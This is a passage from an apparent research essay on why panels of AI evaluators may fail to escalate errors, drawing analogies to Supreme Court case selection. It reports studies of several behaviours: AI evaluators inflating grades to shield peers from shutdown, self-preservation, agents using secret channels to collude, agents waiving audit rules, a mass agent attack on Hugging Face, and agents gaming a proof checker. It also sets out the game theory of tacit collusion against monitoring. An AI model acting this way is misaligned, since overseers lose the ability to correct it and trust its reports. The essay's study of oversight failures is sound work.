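White is a good example. He voted with Chief Justice Burger on 84% of rulings and with Justice Lewis Powell on 78% in the terms they served together from 1983 onward. Yet he voted to hear an average of 223 cases a term, while Burger voted to hear 138 and Powell 118. Because the three usually ruled together, they should have had broadly similar reasons to fear the Court's rulings, so fear of losing is unlikely to explain a gap this large. White's concern about conflicts between lower courts and his unusual capacity for work each explain some of it.

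Blackmun agreed with Justice William Brennan on 77.2% of rulings and with Justice Clarence Thomas on only 44.4%, but in votes on which cases to hear, he agreed with Thomas slightly more often (57.5%) than with Brennan (54.7%). Across all pairs of justices, agreement averaged 66.1% on rulings and 58.1% on which cases to hear. If votes on whether to hear a case were simply early votes on the ruling, the two rates should be about the same. Cordray and Cordray suggest that the difference may also arise because the justices discuss petitions little before voting, so even allies with the same strategic aims may fail to coordinate.

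Cases that the Court took with exactly four votes are harder to reconcile with widespread strategic voting. In the five terms that Cordray and Cordray checked, 38% of these cases ended in a unanimous ruling, compared with about 43% of all cases. In each of the unanimous cases, as many as five justices joined the result after voting against a hearing. Unless they had badly misjudged their colleagues, they were not trying to prevent a ruling they feared. They more likely thought the case was unimportant or a poor vehicle for the question.

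Except for the counts of votes per term, these comparisons cover only cases the Court agreed to hear, so they cannot show how often strategy kept a case out. But they show that justices often disagree about what to hear for reasons unrelated to winning. AI models differ in a similar way, and researchers can measure those differences much more precisely.

### When is it worth asking for help?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, start with a single model that has made a prediction and must either act on it or pass it to a person. Suppose a review costs *r* and an uncorrected error costs *e*, which is larger. The model has a probability *a* of being right. If it escalates, the cost is *r*. If it acts, the cost is zero when it is right and *e* when it is wrong, which averages (1 − *a*)*e*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

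*r* < (1 − *a*)*e*, or equivalently *a* < 1 − *r*/*e*.

The best confidence threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%, and a model that is 80% sure should act. If an error costs ten times as much, the threshold is 90%, and the same model should escalate.

This result assumes that the model estimates its own accuracy correctly. If it overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, a 75% threshold works like a 65% one, and cases where its true accuracy is between the two never reach a reviewer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. A model that underestimates its accuracy wastes reviewers' time by sending them too many cases, and one that overestimates it sends too few, so more errors go uncorrected.

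The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from escalating is *r* + (1 − *q*)*e*, where *r* is the loss from a review and *e* the loss from an error. Once the weaker model has finished its answer, the threshold becomes *q* − *r*/*e*. When *e* is four times *r*, the threshold is 75% with a perfect reviewer but 60% with one who is right 85% of the time. A model that is far from certain can therefore be right not to escalate, because the reviewer may also be wrong.

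In practice, the threshold depends on how an operator counts the costs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated the costs for a content moderation system from reviewers' wages and the business lost to undetected errors. They estimated that a review costs about 64% as much as an error, which would give a threshold of 36% in the simple formula. But they charged the system for every error it missed and also credited it for every error a reviewer caught, which favours more review. The cheapest threshold on their data was near 50%.

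### Eight models with very different thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models behave as the formula recommends. They asked eight models from four families to make binary predictions about cases for which they had records of what people did or decided. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set of predictions, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, was a side test.

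In each trial, the model first read a case and made a prediction. It also received a statistical hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then saw its prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the stated accuracy so they could plot how often each model escalated at each level and estimate its implicit threshold, the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

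| Family | Model and implicit threshold | Model and implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | mini: 53% | nano: 91% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: above 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate never falls to half, so the model would usually escalate even if it knew its prediction was right. Size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, while the larger GPT-5 model's was 38 points lower than its smaller counterpart's. All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, though the decline was uneven for several.

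Suppose Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano are on the same panel, neither favors a particular ruling, and each has an 80% chance of being right about a case. Qwen3.5-9B will usually keep the case and GPT-5-nano will usually escalate it. In terms of the formula, Qwen3.5-9B acts as if an error is a little over twice as bad as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it is about 11 times as bad. Unless the operator has told them how much worse an error is than a review, it is hard to say that either is mistaken.

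If the operator adds a third evaluator and requires two votes to escalate, the case will usually stay where it is when the third is GPT-5-mini and usually go up when it is Llama 4 Maverick. Swapping GPT-5-mini for Llama only replaces a low threshold with a high one, but someone who saw only the panel's decisions might think that Llama had exposed a case the others were hiding.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. To measure this, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and checked how often each model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of the time both without the hint and when told it was 90% accurate, they inferred that it believed it was 90% accurate. They made 304 such comparisons, each for one model on one group of similar cases, such as applicants with high credit scores. The model was overconfident in 201 (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average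 accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. The individual estimates are rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

Averages can hide large errors in a model's estimate of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to the true figure of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. On a mixed caseload it would seem well calibrated while failing to escalate many of the comments it got wrong. Confidence was also largely unrelated to caution. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model on average but still escalated most of its cases.

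The test on self-driving cars suggests that models respond to the type of question as well as to their chance of being right. The six models that took it escalated 68% to 100% of its dilemmas, and the accuracy hint made little difference for most of the models. Unwritten criteria like "moral dilemmas are for humans" may therefore affect what a model escalates.

These experiments are direct evidence about how models decide to escalate, but not about panels. Each model worked alone and escalated its own prediction, with no other evaluators to outvote it and no later ruling to influence, so the experiments could not have revealed strategic silence. They did show that large differences in silence arise without any opportunity for strategy.

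### Changing a model's threshold

If silence comes from a poorly set threshold, an operator should be able to reduce it by explaining the penalties for a wrong answer and for escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident. They counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected penalty, with and without extra reasoning.

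| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, cost information alone has no effect. That is roughly true of Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5-mini gained 11 points. Both models did best when they were given the costs and room to reason about them. The runs with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition rather than 250, so small differences between them may be noise.

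More reasoning without cost information did not help Qwen3.5-9B. Its predictions improved, but it escalated less and acted on too many of them. Bachar and colleagues found a similar problem in content moderation, where asking models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and made it a worse guide to accuracy. An operator who turns on extra reasoning to make evaluators more careful may therefore get fewer escalations.

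Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost of an error and comparing the result with the cost of a review. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost in 98% to 100% of cases, across six cost ratios and several ways of describing the costs. It scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

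But without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when the penalty for an error was four times that for a review. It had learned to apply a threshold but not to recognise when it was wrong. Most evaluators have no reliable hint about each case, so this training would solve only part of the problem.

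Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The extra loss from a poor escalation policy depends mainly on how well the model's confidence matches its chance of success. Confident mistakes are the hardest failures to fix, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer will not escalate it at any sensible threshold.

### How shared mistakes look like agreement

Adding evaluators should help catch confident mistakes, since one evaluator may notice what another missed. How much it helps depends on whether they make different mistakes.

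Suppose three evaluators each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, and the panel escalates whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 48% of cases and are all wrong on 0.8%. Now suppose that all three get the same 10% of cases wrong, and that their errors on the rest are independent and frequent enough to keep each evaluator's overall accuracy at 80%. The panel then escalates only 27% of cases and is unanimously wrong on about 10%.

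| | Independent errors | Half of each evaluator's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each evaluator | 80% | 80% |
| Cases escalated | 48% | 27% |
| Cases all three get wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Nearly one in seven of the second panel's unanimous verdicts is wrong, even though its members agree more often and request review less often, which makes the panel look better from outside. A separate vote on escalation would not solve this, because an evaluator that is confident in a wrong verdict has no reason to vote for review.

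Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often other AI judges repeat one judge's confident errors. They used about 5,000 judgments from seven public benchmarks with human grades, covering material such as student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. One judge was Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were ordinary language models. Jev works so differently from them that it might make different mistakes.

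Rao and Callison-Burch picked out 84 of Jev's most confident errors on questions that ask for a grade on a scale, and looked at the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The expected figure is high because it allows for how often each model gives that particular wrong grade on similar items. For Decider, a similar system from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated Jev's confident errors 94.8% of the time.

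Some of these errors may be disputes about grading. On the tests with several human graders, the graders had disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The AI judges may share an interpretation of the criteria that differs from that of most of the human graders, rather than all having missed something obvious. Either way, a panel that escalates only when its members disagree would not have escalated most of these contested cases, because the AI judges nearly always gave the same verdict.

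Earlier work found the same tendency among models generally. Rao and Callison-Burch note that Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this continues, panels that escalate when their members disagree will escalate less often, because the models will make fewer mistakes and share more of those that remain.

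Shared errors also make escalation less useful when it does happen. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems in which Jev or Decider kept its confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. This often saved money, but with the three cheaper language models it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The language models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors on the verdicts it kept, so escalating those too would have corrected few of the errors. Shaikh's formula treats the reviewer's accuracy as constant across cases, so it overstates the value of a review if the reviewer is weakest on the cases the evaluator gets wrong.

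### A threshold with a guarantee

An operator can also choose a threshold by testing the judge on a calibration set, a collection of cases that people have already judged. As Rao and Callison-Burch describe it, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al., 2025) uses such a set to find a confidence threshold that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with humans.

Suppose an operator wants at least 90% of the verdicts a judge keeps to match a human's. The judge rules on 1,000 calibration cases and gives a confidence score for each verdict. Among verdicts with confidence above 0.6, 84% match the human answer, and among those above 0.8, 94% do. After allowing for sampling error, the operator sets the threshold at 0.8 and escalates everything below it.

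This works even if the judge's confidence is inaccurate, as long as higher confidence goes with more correct verdicts on average. A judge that reports 0.8 when it is right 94% of the time is just as useful as one that reports 0.94. But on one set of learners' essays, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev reported no more confidence in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones. A threshold cannot separate correct verdicts from wrong ones there, so an operator who insisted on the guarantee would have to escalate nearly everything.

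A guarantee of this kind also depends on the new cases resembling the calibration cases and on the judge behaving the same way on both. It would no longer hold if users started posting a new kind of content, or if the developer updated the model without telling anyone. It holds only on average across the cases the judge keeps, so a judge could meet a 90% target overall and still be wrong on half the posts in one dialect. Even if three judges on a panel each meet the target, their remaining errors may fall on the same cases.

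The requirement that the judge behave consistently matters most to the dispute over strategy. A judge that reported its confidence honestly during calibration, then overstated it on certain live cases to keep them from a reviewer, would break the guarantee without changing anything the operator had measured. The method therefore manages thresholds and random error well, but it assumes there is no strategic behaviour and cannot test that assumption.

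### What a fixed threshold cannot explain

Even if models have different thresholds and share many errors, a defender of the strategic view can object that a fixed threshold cannot explain why a voter stays silent more often with some colleagues than with others. One justice, for example, said he blocked petitions about illegally obtained evidence more often under Chief Justice Burger than under Chief Justice Warren.

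This objection applies to individual votes, not to the panel's decision. In the earlier example, replacing GPT-5-mini with Llama 4 Maverick changed what the panel escalated, but the other two evaluators voted exactly as before. Only a change in their votes would count against the non-strategic view.

Even then, the explanation could be innocent. An evaluator that reads the other evaluators' reasons may become more or less sure of its own verdict, as the first evaluator did in the example about drying shirts. It may also adjust to the quality of the reviewer. If avoiding one error is worth ten reviews, Shaikh's formula gives a confidence threshold of 85% for a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, and 75% for one who is right 85% of the time. An evaluator that is 80% sure should therefore escalate to the better reviewer but not to the worse one, even if it has no preferred outcome and aims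 only to avoid errors and unnecessary reviews.

The distinction is harder to draw if the evaluator predicts that the reviewer will get this particular case wrong. Its vote then depends on a forecast of the ruling, so it is strategic by definition, even if the evaluator is only trying to reach the correct answer. The justice who told Perry that he might leave a horrible state-court decision alone could have described his own aim the same way.

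An experimenter could test for a fixed threshold by keeping the case, the evidence and the reported accuracy of an evaluator's colleagues the same, and changing only which ruling those colleagues tend to favour. If the evaluator's vote on escalation changed, it would have to be responding to the likely ruling. The experimenter would still need to find out whether it was voting to help one side win or to avoid a mistake.

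## The collusion view: evaluators may protect one another

The strategic and non-strategic views both explain a panel's silence as the combined result of evaluators acting separately. Each one forecasts the ruling, applies its own threshold or misses the problem. On the collusion view, an evaluator keeps quiet because of its relationship with another evaluator. This is easiest to imagine when evaluators check one another's work, since each could then report problems in the other's.

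### Three kinds of joint silence

Suppose evaluators A and B audit each other's verdicts. Each finds a serious error in the other's work, and neither escalates it. They may have explicitly agreed to this in a message. Or there may be tacit reciprocity, which needs no message: A keeps quiet because B overlooked one of A's errors last week, and A wants that to continue. Or the two may not be coordinating at all, but share a reluctance to get any other model into trouble, so that each would have kept quiet whoever its partner was.

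Only explicit agreement and tacit reciprocity count as collusion. A shared disposition is a non-strategic explanation, but it differs from correlated errors because the evaluators see the problem and let it pass.

An operator who sees only that nobody escalated cannot tell explicit agreement, reciprocity and a shared disposition apart. The operator could distinguish them by changing one condition at a time. Evaluators cannot make an explicit agreement without a channel for messages, and reciprocity should collapse once one partner starts reporting the other. A shared disposition should persist after both changes.

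Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has examples that resemble all three, though none of the agents were evaluators. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and even without one they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. In a separate exercise, 18 of 30 agents that started building a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name.

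The price matching is hard to classify. Each seller may have kept its price high because it expected the others to retaliate against a cut, which would be reciprocity. But agents that choose the same name for a branch of code might also settle on the same price without thinking about retaliation.

Agents' stated reasons do not settle whether they are colluding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which the most collusive model openly wrote that it intended to cooperate, but its stated reasoning was not a faithful account of its behaviour. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

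### When silence pays

Game theory can show when tacit reciprocity would be stable. Suppose evaluators A and B play repeated rounds in which each can report an error by the other or stay silent. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5, perhaps as a reward for finding an error, and the other gets 0.

In a single round, reporting always gives the higher payoff, 5 instead of 3 if the partner is silent and 1 instead of 0 if the partner reports. Both therefore report and get 1, although each would get 3 if both stayed silent.

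Repetition changes this, because a partner can respond to a report in later rounds. Suppose each evaluator stays silent until the other reports it, and from then on always reports. Let *w* be the weight on the future, meaning how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Staying silent forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Reporting now brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Silence is at least as good when

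3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), or equivalently *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

| Weight on the future | Value of staying silent | Value of reporting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The weight can also represent the chance that the two evaluators will meet again. With these payoffs, they can sustain silence without communicating if that chance is at least 50%. A larger reward for reporting makes this harder. If the payoff for a lone report is 9 instead of 5, the weight must be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 75%.

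The argument also requires memory, because an evaluator with no record of earlier cases cannot punish a partner for reporting it. The partners must meet repeatedly, and they must not know which meeting is the last. If both know that the tenth case is the last, each will report the other in it, because no later case remains in which to be punished. Since both will report in the tenth case whatever happens in the ninth, neither has a reason to stay silent in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier case back to the first.

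Finally, an evaluator must be able to see that its partner has reported it. If it notices a report with probability *q*, the same calculation gives a minimum weight of 1/(1 + *q*). An evaluator that notices one report in four needs a weight of at least 80%, and if it never notices, no weight below 100% is enough. Many panels fail this condition. In the coding study by Hamdi and colleagues, for example, the judges could not see one another's answers.

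Even when all these conditions hold, silence is only one possible outcome. If each evaluator expects the other to report, each does best by reporting, so mutual reporting is also stable. Anthropic had agents play a repeated game of this type, a prisoner's dilemma, and let them communicate. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

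The game also assumes that an evaluator gains from another's silence, but an evaluator that simply applies a rubric may gain nothing. The game applies only if the prompt, the training or the operator's use of the results creates such a gain.

### Why justices do not trade votes

The Supreme Court meets the conditions for reciprocity better than almost any AI panel. The same nine justices vote on petitions together for years, remember past disputes and know how their colleagues voted. A justice could offer to trade support for one petition for support on another. Yet Perry found no vote trading, even though all five justices he interviewed acknowledged defensive denials. He also spoke to 64 former clerks, according to Coenen's review of his book, so widespread trading would have been hard to hide.

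The justices bargain over rulings. Perry describes one who thanked a colleague for changing a draft opinion and said he would now be delighted to join it. In one landmark case, a draft circulated twenty times. Perry thought such bargaining was appropriate, even desirable, because it was open. He asked why a justice should not also call a colleague to ask for a vote on a petition.

One possible answer is that a change to an opinion concerns the case the justices are deciding, whereas a trade makes the outcome of one petition depend on an unrelated one. A justice who casts a defensive denial is still judging the case in front of her, and she uses only her own vote. If the justices see it this way, a norm allows them to act strategically on their own but not to make deals.

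The Court's example therefore shows that conditions that favor collusion do not always produce it. But AI evaluators have not spent years in an institution that disapproves of trading. Any similar norm would have to come from their training or instructions, and it might not cover a colleague's errors. Experiments can test how models behave towards one another. In some, models judge other models. In others, they act as players, office workers or problem solvers, whose incentives may be quite different from an evaluator's.

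### Evaluators that stopped enforcing a rule

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran an experiment that comes close to the repeated game. In each round, two agents each checked a piece of code, sent each other a summary of the evidence, and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen its partner's complete log. But the agents had only two exchanges of messages, with at most 200 characters per message, and the logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject everything. The reward favored accepting, because a correct verdict on the partner's work earned 10 points and accepting was usually correct.

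In pairs that never received a reward, the two agents never accepted in the same round. Many pairs that received the reward started to waive the rule. Cahyono took 15 such pairs from each of three models, saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two rounds, and continued it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
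|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty for breaking the rule, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most pairs kept waiving the rule after the reward that had started the practice was gone. Wiping their memories ended the practice every time. This fits a repeated-game explanation, because partners who can't remember past interactions can't reciprocate.

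The results for replacing one agent fit the game much less well. After the reward stopped, the newcomer rejected its partner's work every time. If the remaining agent had been silent only in return for silence, it should soon have started rejecting too. Instead, it went on accepting 73% of the newcomer's work with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often than they had with their old partners, so the newcomer's behaviour had some influence.

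Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had come to believe a summary was enough evidence, whoever their partner was. That is closer to a shared disposition than to a bargain, although the agents acquired it while working together. Nine of the 45 pairs had explicitly agreed to accept each other's work. Those pairs kept accepting it after the reward stopped, but so did nearly all the DeepSeek and Gemini pairs that had made no agreement.

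The agents had stopped enforcing a rule they could not satisfy, but they still rejected errors they could see. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty code, agents with a history of waiving the rule accepted the code in only 2 of 135 cases. "Collusion" is therefore a strong word for some of this behaviour, even though both agents knowingly broke the rule.

The finding still matters for panels because the practice could spread. When Cahyono replaced one Gemini agent and kept the reward in place, both partners were accepting again within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. When the replacement was a different model, the pair still resumed the practice in 69 of 90 runs. An operator who replaces one lax evaluator but leaves the incentive in place may therefore soon have two lax evaluators again.

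### Evaluators that grade a peer

An evaluator can also protect another model that has done nothing for it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in situations where doing their assigned task properly would lead to another model's shutdown. Some of these tasks involved grading. In one, the evaluator had to review another agent's financial results for the year and grade it from A to C. The agent had lost money throughout the year, so the guidelines called for a C, which meant shutdown. In another, the evaluator scored 20 of the agent's answers, which were too poor to reach the pass mark.

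Nobody asked the evaluators to protect the other agent. They learned only about their past dealings with it, such as whether it had been cooperative. All eight models protected peers in at least some of the study's scenarios, including some without grading. They protected cooperative peers more, but also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

An inflated grade has the same effect as a missing escalation, because the failing agent never reaches the person or process that would shut it down. The scenarios are evidence that an evaluator may protect a peer, but they don't show that two evaluators will protect each other, because they did not test whether the evaluator expected a favour in return.

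Some models objected openly. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. A refusal also prevents the evaluation, but the operator can see it and respond, whereas an inflated grade looks like a pass.

A separate group later repeated parts of the study with five of the models. Good relations with the peer again increased protection, and most effects went in the same direction as before, but their sizes were less consistent. Results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, its results had changed too, possibly because Google had altered the model.

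The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the evaluator gave a low score. The four models tested did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. With about 50 trials in each condition, the test could have missed small differences. Still, the result counts against the idea that these models were showing loyalty to other AIs. They may instead be lenient when a bad grade would hurt someone they have worked with, as many human managers are.

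If so, a panel could fail to report a colleague's errors without any collusion, because each evaluator is lenient for its own reasons. The evaluators would also let some human errors pass, which an operator could check by giving them human work with the same faults.

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Rundong Yang studied four models making decisions that could lead to their own shutdown or a peer's. When GPT-4o evaluated itself, it acted to avoid shutdown in 1% of cases if no peer appeared in the scenario and in 43% if one did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2% and 83%. Some models overrode the task, some refused it on principle and some complied fully.

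These changes are large, and they resulted from changing which peers were present with an evaluator. The non-strategic view cannot easily explain them if it assumes that each evaluator applies the same threshold on every panel. But a change in behaviour when a peer is present is not evidence of coordination, because the peer did not have to do anything. A panel could therefore be more lenient than its members are alone, even if they never made a deal.

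Dietrich considers what this could mean for TRUST, a real panel that assesses political statements. Three evaluators score each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable point of view, and a supervisor model combines their scores. If the scores are too far apart, the evaluators see one another's scores and reasons and score the statement again. Dietrich worries that the supervisor might favour an evaluator that runs on the same model, and that the evaluators might go easier on one another in the second round. Dietrich proposes removing the models' names from what the supervisor and evaluators see.

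This is a reasonable precaution, but Dietrich did not measure whether evaluators in TRUST protect one another. A low score in TRUST applies to a politician's statement, and Dietrich describes no threat to shut down an evaluator. The test with human employees also suggests that names may matter less than a friendly history and a harsh consequence, both of which could be present in a panel of anonymous evaluators.

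### Secret channels in games and at work

Explicit agreements require communication, so researchers have offered models private channels to see how the models use them. The agents in these experiments were players and workers, not evaluators.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models two tools for use in competitive games. One was a private channel to another player, and the other gave the two players secret strategic hints. The researchers told the models plainly that the tools were secret and unfair to everyone else, and refusing carried no penalty. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

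Those refusals depended on the wording. When the offer described the tools as private and exclusive without calling them unfair, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models' acceptance rates fell to between 0% and 16%. Many models seem to have something like a norm against secret advantages, but they apply it reliably only when someone points out the problem. If two evaluators gradually start overlooking each other's errors, no one will be there to point it out.

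One of the games, *Liar's Bar*, resembles mutual reporting. Players put cards face down and claim that they match a target, and the next player can challenge the claim. Four small models played the game with and without the tools. Once two players shared a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score roughly tripled. About 74% of their private messages included an explicit promise not to challenge each other, and the players largely kept to this agreement.

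A challenge in a game differs from a report to an operator, though. The players were competing for points, and no one had asked them to keep the game honest. The instruction to maximise points also affected the behaviour of some models. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still always accepted the channel.

Both players had to consent before a tool worked, and this prevented many alliances. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner for the hints at least 95% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation. As a result, although GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, only 3% of those offers led to a working alliance.

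*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use a private channel to collude. Agents worked in teams to assign software jobs, schedule meetings or arrange hospital transfers, with instructions to do what was best for the whole team. The researchers then gave two members of each team a private channel. They measured how much better the pair did than their teammates, relative to the best choices open to each agent, and had an AI judge score the pair's messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

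With no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the score for the messages rose by a point or more in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its combined reward, the advantage and the score for the messages each rose in 15 models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models show some tendency to collude without being told to. The count of 11 is weak support for this. If the channel had made no difference, the advantage would still have risen in 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time by chance. The count of 15 is much harder to explain by chance, but those pairs had instructions to serve their own interests. The private channel also let the pair communicate more, so any advantage could come partly from better planning rather than secrecy.

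The more useful finding for oversight is that agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then chose actions that did not serve the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. Across models, the relationship between the score for the messages and the advantage in actions was weak and slightly negative. An operator who reads evaluators' messages might therefore accuse a pair that went on to report each other properly, and miss a pair that did not.

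### Agents that help strangers and agents that report them

The largest known case of coordination between agents happened by accident at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were working on security tasks, not evaluating one another, and many had been given impossible tasks. Those that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but took part partly because they wanted to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The repeated game does not explain that risk well, because an agent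 whose run is about to end has few future interactions to protect. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale against their operator's wishes, but it does not show that evaluators on a panel would keep quiet to protect one another.

Agents do not always side with their peers. tbreak reports that in September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical problems. The agents were told not to cheat. After the group had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Clark writes in *Import AI 472* that the trick spread through a shared library, and that within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

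By the researchers' count, 9 agents used the trick readily and 5 joined in after hesitating. 24 agents refused to cheat and objected, for example by warning other agents, posting public complaints or filing bug reports. The remaining 62 never noticed. Nearly two-thirds of the 38 that took a side opposed the cheating without any human prompting. A few agents that had used the trick also reported the flaw and suggested how to fix it.

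This is good evidence against a general rule of silence among AI agents. All 100 ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any strong loyalty to copies of oneself should have appeared here. However, the honest agents had a reason to complain. A problem left the pool once someone appeared to have solved it, so each false proof took away their chance to solve it properly. Evaluators that protect one another's errors would instead benefit from each other's silence. The study also covers a single event that the researchers had not planned to test, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes it as a case study rather than a benchmark.

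The objections did not stop the cheating. As Clark recounts, the agents could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody was monitoring that channel at the time. The agents also had no way to remove a false proof or formally dispute it. The list of results showed 71 solved problems and no sign that a quarter of the agents had objected.

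## Do AI evaluators respond to consequences and predict their colleagues?

An evaluator can strategically hold a case back on its own, but it must prefer one ruling over another and predict which ruling the case would get. Researchers have tested language models for something like each of these conditions, but not both together, and not on a panel that picks its own cases.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will do

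*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a stake. It examines whether AI judges change their verdicts when they learn what will happen to the model they are judging. The judges saw the same 1,520 responses throughout, and only their instructions varied. The responses answered questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. They were split equally among good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline answers. On household chemicals, for instance, the good answer explained what not to mix and what to do after an accident, while the borderline answer described the reactions and left out the warnings.

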